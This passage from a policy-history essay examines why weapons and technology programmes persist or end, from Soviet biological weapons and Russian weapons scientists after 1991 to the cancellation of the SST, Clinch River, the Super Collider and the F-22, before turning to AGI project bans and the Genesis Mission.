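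Biopreparat cannot have caused the decision to violate the treaty, because it did not yet exist, but biological weapons already had a constituency. The army had its own biological laboratories, and the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a senior figure in the Academy of Sciences, had urged Brezhnev to apply the new genetics to weapons. Ovchinnikov's field had suffered badly under Stalin, and military money was a way to rebuild it. Many Soviet officials also held the convenient, though possibly sincere, belief that Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons was a trick and that American work continued in secret.

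Secrecy protected Biopreparat much better than it had protected Fort Detrick, because few Soviet scientists outside the programme knew enough to object. When anthrax escaped from an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the authorities blamed bad meat. Even senior Soviet diplomats who said their country was complying with the Biological Weapons Convention may not have known the truth.

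Alibek wrote that in 1990 he drafted an order for Gorbachev ending Biopreparat's weapons work, and that his superior added a clause keeping the factories ready for production. If this is accurate, officials obstructed restraint by changing the wording of the order. But Alibek also said that in the mid-1980s Gorbachev had approved a plan to expand the programme, in which case the officials had for years been carrying out their leader's policy. Alibek later worked in American biodefence, where his knowledge was more valuable if the Soviet threat had been large.

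Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the biological weapons programme had existed. The *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* lists extensive material on eliminating biological weapons, so historians have some documents to compare with the memoirs. But Russia has never opened the army's main biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, and records of who argued for what in 1972 and 1973 remain scarce.

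### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. This rule was meant to prevent radars that could guide a national missile defence. In 1983 American satellites found a huge early-warning radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, facing north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land. Soviet officials said it was for tracking satellites. Gorbachev halted construction in 1987, and in October 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

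The usual explanation for the location of the Krasnoyarsk radar is that the military wanted to fill a gap in its warning network, and that a site allowed by the ABM Treaty would have cost more and taken longer because it meant building on frozen ground in the far north or east. The leadership approved the cheaper site, putting the planners' convenience ahead of the treaty. But this is weak evidence of an industry protecting its work, because the legal site would have given the builders more to do. Shevardnadze said that the leadership had needed years to learn the whole truth, but he had reason to blame his predecessors, since he joined the Politburo in 1985, after work on the radar began.

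### Industry, generals and the American threat

The General Staff had more to lose from the 1987 treaty than the factories did. By the late 1970s it planned to win a war in Europe with conventional forces, and it relied on the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile, to deter NATO from using nuclear weapons first. Hines's witnesses said every part of this strategy was ready by the spring of 1987. That December Gorbachev signed the treaty, which gave up the SS-20. Yet the General Staff under Akhromeyev had drafted the disarmament proposal of January 1986, which included removing these missiles from Europe. Its officers may have advised restraint against the institution's apparent interest because they thought nuclear war was unwinnable, or because they expected the Americans to refuse.

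American behaviour explains many of the types of weapon the Soviet Union developed. Hines found that Soviet designers followed the United States into multiple warheads, cruise missiles and much else. American behaviour explains the quantities less well. An analyst at a missile forces institute reported that in 1979 the Soviet Union had ten times as many missiles in storage as on alert, which no American programme required. Ideology made the threat seem larger, because Soviet doctrine assumed that capitalist states were inherently aggressive. Nearly all the former officials said that they had expected an American first strike, so industrialists rarely had to persuade anyone that another missile might be needed.

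Podvig blames the industry more than most writers do. He thinks Soviet leaders wanted limits on SDI partly because they could not otherwise resist their own ministries' demands for a matching programme. If so, an arms control agreement was a way to restrain those ministries as well as the United States. He bases this on one official's collection, which covers the missile and space ministries in detail but the Politburo's discussions less fully. Soviet spending figures are too unreliable to show how much each programme cost. Officials also seldom cancelled projects formally and instead let them run out of money and political support, so historians often cannot say when a project ended or who ended it.

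## What happens to weapons scientists when programmes end

In 1977 the director of Livermore warned Congress that a test ban would drive away his best scientists. After 1991 defenders of weapons laboratories could argue, more alarmingly, that scientists who lost their jobs might go to work for Iran or North Korea. Both arguments use the experts as a reason not to stop. The Soviet collapse is the best evidence on both, because it impoverished a huge number of weapons experts within a few years, regardless of whether anyone thought that was safe.

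### The science centres

State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, according to Ball and Gerber's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*. The National Academies reported that in the mid-1990s a mid-level researcher's pay was usually estimated at about $100 a month, and that some institutes stopped paying salaries for a time.

Congress had begun to respond in 1991 with legislation named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The Nunn-Lugar programmes helped Russia destroy weapons and guard nuclear material, and also created civilian jobs for weapons scientists, as the Arms Control Association explains. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It began work provisionally in March 1994 while it waited for the Russian parliament to ratify the agreement,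 according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. A sister centre in Kyiv did similar work in Ukraine. In 1994 the US Department of Energy also started Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), which paired former Soviet institutes with American laboratories and companies.

By the end of 2012 the Moscow centre had supported 2,764 projects worth $868 million, according to ISTC's *Annual Report 2012* (2012). Of this, $541 million went directly to 75,180 scientists, about four-fifths of them in Russia. That averages about $7,200 each over 18 years, equal to six years' pay at $100 a month. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) records the Department of Energy's claim in 2007 that IPP had topped up the salaries of more than 16,770 people. The two totals probably overlap, because IPP paid some of its scientists through the centres.

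### Who would consider North Korea

Deborah Ball, an analyst at Livermore, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes in 2002 and 2003. They asked whether the scientists would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. About a fifth said they would. The share was 12 per cent among those who had received a Western grant and 25 per cent among those who had not. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber judged the Western aid programmes a success overall.

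The fifth of scientists who said they would consider a job abroad would not necessarily have taken one, and many of them may have had no dangerous expertise to offer. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the sample left out the bomb designers, who had caused much of the alarm. In the sample, scientists who had done weapons-related research were as willing to go as the others.

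The comparison between grant-holders and everyone else is also weaker than it looks. Scientists who win Western grants probably have better reputations and more foreign colleagues, so they might have been less willing to go to North Korea anyway. About 12 per cent of the sample had applied for a Western grant without success. They would make a fairer comparison than people who never applied, but the 25 per cent figure combines the two groups. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue* also reports that Russian grants did not reduce willingness to go, which is odd if scientists simply needed money. Perhaps Western grants were larger, or contact with Western colleagues mattered, or the grants went to people who already favoured ties with the West. The State Department's science centre programme paid for the survey to find out whether its own grants worked, and Livermore took part in IPP, so neither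 was a neutral party.

### What $500 did

The economist Ina Ganguli found a better way to separate the effect of a grant from the kind of person who gets one. In 1993 a foundation set up by George Soros gave $500, roughly a year's salary, to each of more than 26,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union. Applicants needed three papers in approved journals since 1988. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) compared scientists who just qualified with similar ones who missed out because the earliest of their three papers had appeared in 1987.

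About 26 per cent of scientists just above the cutoff got a grant. Because records were imperfect, so did 11 per cent of those just below it. Between 1998 and 2002, 55.4 per cent of the first group and 49.5 per cent of the second were still publishing. So for every 100 scientists, being above the cutoff led to about 15 more grants and about six more people staying in science. If the grants caused the whole difference, they kept about 40 per cent of those 15 extra recipients in science, which is also Ganguli's estimate. The grants more than doubled the number of papers these recipients published in the first four years.

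Ganguli found no clear effect on emigration overall. Among scientists in Moscow who kept publishing, she estimated that a grant cut emigration by 32 percentage points. The direction may be right, but the size is hard to believe, since only about 10 per cent of the scientists just below the cutoff, in and outside Moscow, ever published from abroad. A separate grant of $1,000 for the teams of leading scientists raised emigration among the team leaders by almost six percentage points, probably because it kept them productive enough to attract foreign offers. The abstract of the final version, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), reports effects on publishing and on staying in science but not on emigration.

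Ganguli studied basic researchers rather than weapons designers, and could follow them only through their papers. A physicist who joined a secret laboratory in Iran would have stopped publishing, and so would have looked the same in her data as one who left science for ordinary work. So we know that small sums kept people in science, but not whether they kept anyone out of a foreign weapons programme.

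### How many experts sold what they knew

Schweitzer (2000) reports in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons experts had sold their secrets by 2000, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. He had been the Moscow centre's first director, so he had no reason to play down the danger.

Publicly confirmed cases of former weapons scientists helping foreign nuclear programmes are still very rare, and the best-known one is disputed. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that an outside expert had given Iran important technical help. Other sources named him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for three decades at a Soviet nuclear weapons institute. *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (The Diplomat, 2011) reports that he denies helping Iran's nuclear programme and says his work at the institute was unrelated to nuclear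 weapons.

Experts could also pass on knowledge without leaving home. Parrish and Robinson (2000) report that the Russian government, citing national security, closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg in July 1998. Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a summary of a 1999 GAO audit, says that some of the scientists IPP was meant to help had kept assisting weapons programmes in Russia and other countries. If so, the American payments did not always achieve their purpose.

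A short list of known cases is only partly reassuring, because a successful sale would stay secret. The National Academies also point out that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave the Soviet Union secrets of the first American atomic bomb, could do serious damage. But there is no sign that unemployed experts left for hostile states in large numbers, as Washington had feared. Russian laboratories lost many talented scientists, mostly to the West, and Ganguli's *Who Leaves and Who Stays* found that these emigrants were younger and more productive than those who stayed.

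It's hard to know how much the aid contributed. The obvious comparison would be with countries whose weapons scientists got less help.

### South Africa and Iraq

South Africa made no large effort to re-employ its weapons scientists after President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of the country's six nuclear bombs in 1990. Some of the dismissed workers reportedly threatened in 1994 to reveal secrets unless they received more severance pay, but there is no public evidence that any of them built a bomb for another country. In 2004, South African police found uranium-enrichment equipment meant for Libya at an engineering firm. One of the men behind the order, Gerhard Wisser, had supplied South Africa's own enrichment programme in the 1980s. He was a businessman working with the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, so a jobs scheme for scientists would probably not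 have reached him.

South Africa's chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, caused more worry. Its head, the cardiologist Wouter Basson, travelled to Libya after the government closed the programme in 1993. The United States and Britain complained, and in 1995 Nelson Mandela's government hired him as a military doctor, partly to keep an eye on him. This cost one salary and did not require reviving the programme. Daan Goosen, who had run the main biological laboratory, still had some of its bacteria in 2002, when he offered to sell them to the United States for $5 million and the right to bring colleagues there. Employing Goosen would not by itself have dealt with the bacteria, which somebody should have collected and destroyed.

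In May 2003 the American occupation authorities in Iraq dissolved the army and barred senior members of the ruling Baath Party from public jobs. The State Department announced a small scheme for weapons scientists only at the end of the year, and IPP began work in Iraq in 2004. The American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that insurgents who tried to make chemical weapons in those years used a chemist with no weapons experience and failed. But according to the American military, an engineer known as Abu Malik, who had worked at Saddam Hussein's main chemical weapons plant, joined al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005 and later worked for the Islamic State. The military said it killed him in January 2015. The Islamic State used mustard gas later that year.

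This is very close to what people feared in 1991. However, Iraq had stopped making chemical weapons in 1991, so the end of the programme is unlikely to have driven Abu Malik to al-Qaeda 14 years later. The invasion and its aftermath are more plausible causes. A good job in 2003 might have kept him away, or he may have had political reasons that no salary would have changed.

### An aid programme with its own constituency

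Fear of unemployed weapons scientists also helped to support spending on people who were not weapons scientists. In 2007, GAO examined 97 IPP projects that had paid about 6,450 people. More than half of these people had never claimed any weapons experience, and 972 were too young to have contributed to Soviet weapons. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger staff.

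A senior Russian atomic energy official told the auditors that his country's economy was strong and no longer needed IPP. But the Department of Energy had no plan for ending the scheme, and was funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department thought no longer needed American help. GAO concluded that the department had extended IPP to Iraq and Libya, and to work on civilian nuclear power, to keep the scheme relevant. American laboratories also had a financial interest in the scheme, since 63 per cent of the early spending stayed in the United States, according to Internet Scout. The move into Iraq may still have been sensible, as Abu Malik's career suggests, even if the department was acting out of self-interest.

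The Moscow centre was also supposed to be temporary. Schweitzer (2012) recalls that it ran on an interim basis for 18 years, and that in the early years the number of institutes waiting for money grew from a few dozen to several hundred. But in 2010 Russia announced that it would leave. According to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*, Russian scientists could not prevent this because they had lost political influence while the security services had gained it.

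### Paying people without keeping the programme

Most of the scientists the Moscow centre supported stayed at institutes that did weapons work. The centre did not always pay for all of their time, and GAO warned in 1995 that they could spend the rest of it on weapons, according to the National Academies. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, thought that the centre's support for these institutes had probably undone whatever good the centre did (China Daily's *Russia abandons $1B Western aid to weapons program* (2011)). Adriaan van der Meer, who had run the centre, credited it with building a civilian research community almost from nothing, in a country where 85 per cent of scientists had once worked in military laboratories (The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program*). Both could be right, since a grant for environmental research might start a physicist on a civilian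 career and also help to cover his institute's running costs.

A government worried about what its experts might do can pay them to do something else. The conversion of Fort Detrick to cancer research gave some of its staff that chance, and a hospital job gave Basson the same chance. This is also fairly cheap. The Moscow centre spent about $48 million a year on average, while the Clinton administration guaranteed the American nuclear weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year. Russian salaries were much lower, but that can't explain most of the gap. The American money also maintained a stockpile and kept teams of designers together.

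A government that may want to restart the work needs to keep its teams together, so Livermore's 1977 warning was reasonable for a country that still wanted to design warheads. But for a government that wants a lasting ban, the gradual loss of design skills is a benefit. It would still need to pay attention to the experts' livelihoods and to who holds the dangerous materials, but it would have no reason to keep the programme going.

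### AI researchers

A government that closed an AGI project would not leave its researchers as poor as Soviet physicists, because most of them could probably find well-paid private work. The fear that experts will be left destitute is therefore a poor reason to keep such a project open. Retention payments would also have less effect. Ganguli found that $500 was enough to keep scientists outside Moscow in science, but not those in Moscow, who had better alternatives. AI researchers have far better alternatives than either group.

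The larger difficulty is that scientists might continue the same work elsewhere. A bomb designer who leaves a laboratory loses access to plutonium and a test site, but an AI researcher who leaves a government project can join a company that already has the computers. If the ban doesn't cover that company, the government has moved the work without stopping it. Knowledge also spreads more easily in AI, through published papers, shared code and job changes. Someone who steals a copy of a trained model gets a working system as well as the knowledge of how to build one, and a government needs good computer security to prevent that, however well it pays its staff.

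The Soviet case would be a closer guide if governments also banned advanced AI work in private companies. Many specialists would then lose their jobs at once, and a country outside the ban could offer them salaries and computing power. Paying them to work on permitted kinds of AI might be worth the money, as the science centres probably were, and would not require continuing the banned project.

Without such a wide ban, the argument that a country would lose its expertise is weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. Private companies would keep training people, and a government that changed its mind could hire them. The exception is anything a state project had learned in secret, which only its own staff might know.

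## Programmes that were cancelled, and how often programmes end

The weapons laboratories and missile defence attract attention partly because they lasted. Congress has also stopped large projects after spending heavily on them. The four American projects in this table all had contractors, workers and legislators who wanted them to continue.

| Project | Federal money spent | Where the work was | Deciding vote |
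|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic transport | Nearly $1 billion | Mainly Washington State (airframe) and Ohio (engines) | Senate, 24 March 1971: 46–51 against restoring $134 million |
| Clinch River breeder reactor | More than $1.5 billion | Tennessee, with reactor companies in Pennsylvania and California | Senate, 26 October 1983: 56–40 to deny further money |
| Superconducting Super Collider | About $2 billion | Texas, with contracts in nearly every state | House, 19 October 1993: 282–143 against funding |
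| F-22 fighter production | More than $60 billion | Georgia, Texas, Washington State and Connecticut, with suppliers in 44 states | Senate, 21 July 2009: 58–40 to remove $1.75 billion |

### The airliner and the breeder reactor

The supersonic transport (SST) was to be an American rival to Concorde, the British and French airliner. The government had agreed to pay most of the cost of two prototypes because Boeing would not take the risk alone. The main trade union federation and Washington State's two senators, Henry Jackson and Warren Magnuson, supported the project. President Nixon's administration also wanted $134 million for it, according to the *1971 Scorecard Vote* from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that opposed the aircraft.

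Opponents first organised over the sonic boom, the loud bang a supersonic aircraft makes along its whole route. Senator William Proxmire attacked the subsidy. Experts were divided. Richard Garwin, who later wrote to President Carter about the test ban, chaired a panel in 1969 that advised Nixon to drop the supersonic transport. The White House kept the panel's report secret, but Garwin testified against the project the next year. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's 1974 book, opens by quoting an angry defender of the aircraft, who found it "downright frightening" that so many prominent scientists had lent their names to the opposition, and complained that some of them had also opposed the hydrogen bomb.

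At least one House member changed their vote on the SST because of money. The member had always supported the programme, but told colleagues in March 1971 that loopholes in the contracts might cost the public its entire $1.3 billion stake, and wanted no more spending until the government closed them (Congressional Record, 1971).

In May the House narrowly voted to revive the SST. Boeing then said restarting would cost at least another $500 million because it had already begun to break up its team. The Senate refused to revive the project. Unlike the B-1 bomber, the SST had no continuing research programme to keep it going.

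The Clinch River reactor in Tennessee, meant to demonstrate a breeder (a reactor that produces more plutonium fuel than it uses), took much longer to cancel. In 1972 the government and the electricity industry expected to split its $500 million cost evenly. Nixon then persuaded Congress to fix the industry's share at $250 million regardless of the final cost, according to the League's *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor II* (1977). By 1977 the estimated cost had risen to $2.2 billion. The companies had little reason to stop the project, because taxpayers would pay for all the overruns.

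Carter opposed the reactor, but Congress kept funding it. A House amendment that year would have given it $33 million, just enough to close it down, instead of the planned $150 million (League of Conservation Voters, *1977 Scorecard Vote*, 1977). The amendment failed. A proposal to make industry pay half of any costs above $2.5 billion also failed, by 196 votes to 206. President Reagan then supported the reactor, although his budget director, David Stockman, had opposed it on economic grounds as a congressman. Howard Baker of Tennessee, the Senate majority leader, also defended it. Another attempt to cut it failed in July 1981, by 186 votes to 206, when the cost had reached $3.2 billion (League of Conservation Voters, *1981 Scorecard Vote*).

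By 1983 environmentalists, conservative taxpayers' groups and free-market economists were working against the Clinch River breeder reactor. Electricity demand had grown more slowly than expected and uranium was cheap, so there was less need for a breeder. Congress asked for a plan to shift more of the cost to private investors. The resulting plan still left the government with most of the risk, and the Republican-controlled Senate voted against the project even though its majority leader and the Republican president supported it.

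### When construction begins

*The Technology Pork Barrel*, by Cohen, Noll and Banks, presents six case histories of federal technology programmes, including the SST and Clinch River, and examines the political forces that keep such programmes going or end them. Construction money is an important part of that politics because research employs only a few specialists in a few places, while building a full-size plant or a fleet also involves steelworks, construction unions and hundreds of suppliers. A project therefore gains many of its defenders just as it becomes expensive.

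The savings from cancelling a programme also shrink as it spends its budget, which gives even a legislator with no jobs at stake a reason to continue it. In 1981, Clinch River had used a little over $1 billion of its expected $3.2 billion, so stopping would have saved about $2.2 billion. If the government had spent $2.8 billion, stopping would have saved only $400 million, minus the cost of closing the site. A study that finds support rising with expenditure therefore has to separate the influence of contractors from the effect of shrinking savings.

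Neither project had got far. Boeing had not finished a prototype, and workers began clearing the Clinch River site only in September 1982. This fits the idea that a project is easier to stop before construction, but the other two were cancelled at a later stage.

### The collider and the fighter

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator planned for a 54-mile circular tunnel under Waxahachie, Texas. Reagan approved it in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate was around $11 billion, and workers had dug about 14 miles of tunnel.

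Half the states had competed for the site of the Superconducting Super Collider, which gave their legislators a reason to support it until Texas won in 1988. After that, most states could expect only small contracts. The Texas delegation still defended the collider, as did particle physicists such as Steven Weinberg, who argued that they could not answer their most basic questions with any other machine. Philip Anderson, another Nobel laureate, told Congress that other branches of physics would make better use of the money. Foreign governments contributed far less than the Department of Energy had promised.

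On 23 June 1993 the House saved the space station by one vote. The next day it voted 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas. Many members wanted to show that they could cut something, and the collider had a narrower set of supporters than the station. The Senate restored the money, but the House refused it again in October. President Clinton had asked Congress to keep funding the collider, but he supported it much less keenly than George H. W. Bush, a Texan who had left office in January. The end of the Cold War had also weakened the argument that the country needed the collider for its prestige.

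The F-22 was in full production when the government stopped buying it. Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, decided in April 2009 to end the order at 187 aircraft. He said the fighter had not flown a mission in Iraq or Afghanistan, and he wanted money for those wars and for the F-35, a newer and supposedly cheaper fighter. The Senate Armed Services Committee nevertheless added $1.75 billion for seven more F-22s, or $250 million each. Obama threatened to veto the bill.

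Lockheed Martin said 95,000 jobs depended directly or indirectly on the F-22. Two Democrats voted against their own president: Christopher Dodd of Connecticut, where Pratt & Whitney made the engines, and Patty Murray of Washington, where Boeing made the wings. They also had serious military arguments on their side. The general in charge of the Air Force's combat aircraft warned that 187 F-22s would be too few. But the Air Force's top leaders publicly accepted Gates's decision, and so did Lockheed, which also made the F-35. The company's F-22 line was closing while its F-35 line was growing, much as Kurth's follow-on pattern would predict.

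The F-22 is evidence that a government can end a programme even during production, despite opposition from a large and widely spread constituency. It is weaker evidence about whether a government will give up a capability, because the Air Force kept the F-22s it had and got a different fighter.

### How many agencies die

Four cancelled programmes are not a representative sample, and neither are four famous programmes that survived. Researchers have counted endings more systematically for government agencies than for large technology projects.

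Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, found that 148 of the 175 agencies that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. This death rate of 15 per cent over fifty years supported the common view that agencies hardly ever end.

Kaufman's method missed any agency that both began and ended between the two dates. The New Deal created many such agencies. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) lists 63 federal bodies from Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Of these, 43 had ended before 1973, including the Civilian Conservation Corps and the Works Progress Administration, and only 16 still existed in 2007. Kaufman also covered only agencies in the executive departments, many of which performed old and basic functions of government.

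Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, instead followed 426 agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 251 had ended by the end of 1997. His article gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Lewis then estimated what raised an agency's risk of ending in a given year, if it had survived until then:

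- A president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation raised the risk by about 67 per cent.
- The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when they were divided.
- A complete change, from one party controlling everything to the other controlling everything, more than tripled it.
- Agencies created by law faced about half the risk of those created by executive action.

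Neither a separate line in the federal budget nor a larger starting budget made a statistically clear difference to an agency's chances of survival, although Lewis had expected large agencies to be safer. This counts against the idea that spending alone protects an agency, but a budget is a crude measure of political support. The Chemical Warfare Service, for example, had a small budget and many supporters.

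Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used a revised version of the same data and found that an agency's risk of termination starts low, peaks at about five years and then mostly falls. The older theory held that the risk is highest when an agency is new and falls each year as it gains supporters. Half of the agencies lasted 12 years or less.

They explain the delay by how slowly politicians learn which agencies are failing. An agency usually attracts notice only when something goes wrong, such as a scandal or an accident, which is rare. Abolishing it is expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until they have seen enough failures to be fairly sure. Once the worst agencies have been abolished, those that remain have mostly given little cause for alarm. On this account, the risk of abolition can fall as agencies age even if none of them gains a defender.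 The falling risk is therefore poor evidence that constituencies grow stronger over time, although it doesn't rule that out.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to end when the budget deficit was high. Closing an agency often saves little at first, because the government must pay for severance and relocation, may have to placate the agency's supporters, and usually gives its duties to somebody else. Stopping a half-built collider saves the remaining construction costs, a difference that may help explain why legislators talked constantly about saving money in the four cancellations.

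In a 2010 article, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal domestic spending programmes established between 1971 and 2003, rather than agencies. They too found that programmes were far from permanent, and that a programme was more likely to end or shrink if the parties' strength in Congress had changed since its creation.

### What counts as a death

The National Archives shows why these studies disagree. In 1949 it became part of another agency, with a slightly different name and some new duties. Lewis counted this as one agency ending and another beginning. Boin and colleagues counted it as the same agency because it had kept its head, its staff and its building. Kaufman's definition of a death was even stricter. British studies differ in the same way. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, report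 that two studies of British public bodies, each covering 23 years, found that 58 and 71 per cent had ended. They warn that researchers cannot simply combine such figures, because some studies count a merger or even a new name as a death.

Lewis counted the ending of agencies, but restraint depends on whether the work stopped. In 1995 a Republican Congress abolished both the Bureau of Mines and the National Biological Service. Most of the bureau's functions ended with it, while most of the service's staff and functions moved to the Geological Survey. Lewis's data record both as terminations. The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946 and abolished in 1975, would probably count as a termination under his rules too, yet Los Alamos and Livermore went on designing warheads under its successors. Lewis also left out research institutions such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.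 His figure of 59 per cent is good evidence that government bodies do not last for ever, but it may greatly overstate how often technology programmes end. The four cancelled projects would also be missing from his figures, because the departments that ran them survived.

### What made cancellation possible

All four projects had run far over their early estimates. Overruns alone cannot explain the cancellations, since the B-1 also doubled in price and was eventually built. They seem to have mattered most when they gave a new group a reason to object. Clinch River's opponents were mainly environmentalists at first, and they needed the support of conservatives who disliked the subsidy. The collider's rising budget threatened other scientists' grants, and its supporters had to defend it in the same week as the space station. Gates could offer the Air Force another fighter instead.

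A determined president stopped the biological weapons programme in 1969, and another helped to stop the F-22. But Nixon, Reagan and Clinton all wanted to keep the projects that Congress cancelled while they were in office. Congress had an advantage because either chamber could vote down a project that needed new money every year. Clinch River survived at least four attempts to stop or limit it before it lost a vote.

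A change of party mattered less in these four cases than in the studies of agencies. It helped opponents of the F-22, but Clinch River ended under the same president and Senate majority that had protected it. Boin and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the New Deal bodies that ended did so under a Democratic president and Congress, so the party that had created them usually closed them. Party control made more difference after 1994. The Heritage Foundation reported that the new Republican Congress ended 13 of 36 agencies it had recommended abolishing, and cut the funding of another 12 by at least a tenth. In July 2025, a Republican Congress again took back money, this time for public broadcasting and foreign aid, which fiscal conservatives had wanted to end for decades, according to the Marshall Independent's *The End of Immortality in Washington* (2025), a partisan column.

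Supporters can still help a programme survive. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four* (2012) compares three agencies that Congress abolished with the National Endowment for the Arts, which survived, and argues that a lively network of supporters helped the endowment resist. Because only one agency survived, the comparison cannot rule out other explanations.

Cost did more than danger to end these projects. The SST is a partial exception, because noise and possible damage to the ozone layer united many of its opponents. Early opponents of Clinch River also stressed danger. The League's *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1975) warned that terrorists could make bombs from its plutonium, and an amendment to delete money for early construction items lost that year by 91 votes. The 1977 amendment on sharing the overruns lost by ten. The two votes are not strictly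 comparable, because the second proposal was milder and the president was more sympathetic. But many legislators who were willing to keep a dangerous reactor objected to paying for all of its overruns. Opponents of a dangerous project that stayed within its budget would have had much more trouble finding a majority.

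## The groups forming around AI: the Genesis Mission and the private companies

In the United States, a large public AI programme and a much larger private industry are both acquiring defenders, although there is no national AGI project for Congress to cancel. The public programme is the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science and does not try to build AGI. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy runs it. The department is connecting supercomputers, laboratory instruments, AI models and scientific data to speed up research, with the stated aim of doubling the country's scientific productivity within ten years.

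### A year of recruiting

The Department of Energy announced the first 278 Genesis Mission projects on 22 July 2026. According to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. Including partners, 342 institutions take part, among them 157 companies and 16 of the department's 17 national laboratories, and therefore at least two of the three nuclear weapons laboratories.

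On paper, the selected projects are spread as widely as the B-1 bomber's contracts, which reached 48 states. The department's announcement mentions "all 50 states", but the phrase may describe where the applications came from rather than where the winners are. The department also said that selecting a project did not yet commit it to paying. It had offered about $293 million for the competition. Split evenly, that would be roughly $1 million per project, a sum few universities would fight hard over, though the largest award, for nuclear energy, is worth $60 million over three years.

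The larger awards have gone to fewer places. Graham (2026) reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that in October the department gave $159 million to second-phase projects, along with $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship. ExecutiveGov lists 12 institutions leading the second-phase projects, in only five states: four in Massachusetts, three each in California and Illinois, and one each in Tennessee and Washington. Some of the money may reach other states through the institutions' partners, but most senators do not yet have a large Genesis project based in their state.

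More than 15 federal agencies have together committed over $5 billion to Genesis, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*. Congress has not approved a separate sum of that size, so much of the money presumably comes from the agencies' existing research budgets. The Defense Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration plan to use AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. If that works, Genesis will gain the support of agencies whose constituencies formed long before its own.

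By November 2026, companies had promised $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. In July the department had announced only a little over $800 million from its partners. Much of the companies' contribution is computing time, access to AI models and tokens, the units in which AI companies measure model use. These cost a company less to give than they would cost a laboratory to buy. A scientist who builds a project around one company's model may also become a paying customer later. The programme's consortium, which includes universities and philanthropies as well as companies, grew from about 40 members in July to about 70.

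The most revealing recruit is Farren Isaacs, who designs synthetic genomes at Yale. In January 2026 he learned that the government was ending a programme whose grant he had hoped to renew. He then won money from Genesis (Riddle, 2026, *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*). His laboratory was already developing AI for genome design, so he did not have to change his subject much. Rebecca Thorpe argued that dependence on military spending matters more than the amount spent, and the same may be true of Genesis. The administration has terminated or frozen thousands of other grants, and a scientist with few alternatives has more reason to defend the funding that remains. But Isaacs needed research money, not AI money in particular, so a government that wanted to end Genesis could probably satisfy many scientists like him with ordinary grants.

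The same cuts could turn other scientists against the programme. The president's budget for 2027 proposed a 55 per cent reduction for the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's basic research. *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) quotes Asad Ramzanali, a science official in the Biden administration, who welcomed the Genesis grants but worried about this reduction. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs Genesis, has also disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Physicists whose grants were at risk helped to defeat the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993. Genesis is more useful to other fields than the collider was, since biologists and chemists can apply for its money, but this will not help those whose applications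 fail.

### Congress and the $1.2 billion

Gil told FedScoop that Genesis would take a decade and could not succeed at the intended scale "without Congress making it their own". In April the department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, had said that it needed "a lot more" money, especially for later years, and planned demonstrations at the White House and on Capitol Hill (FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*). He also said that some strict opponents of spending in both parties supported the programme.

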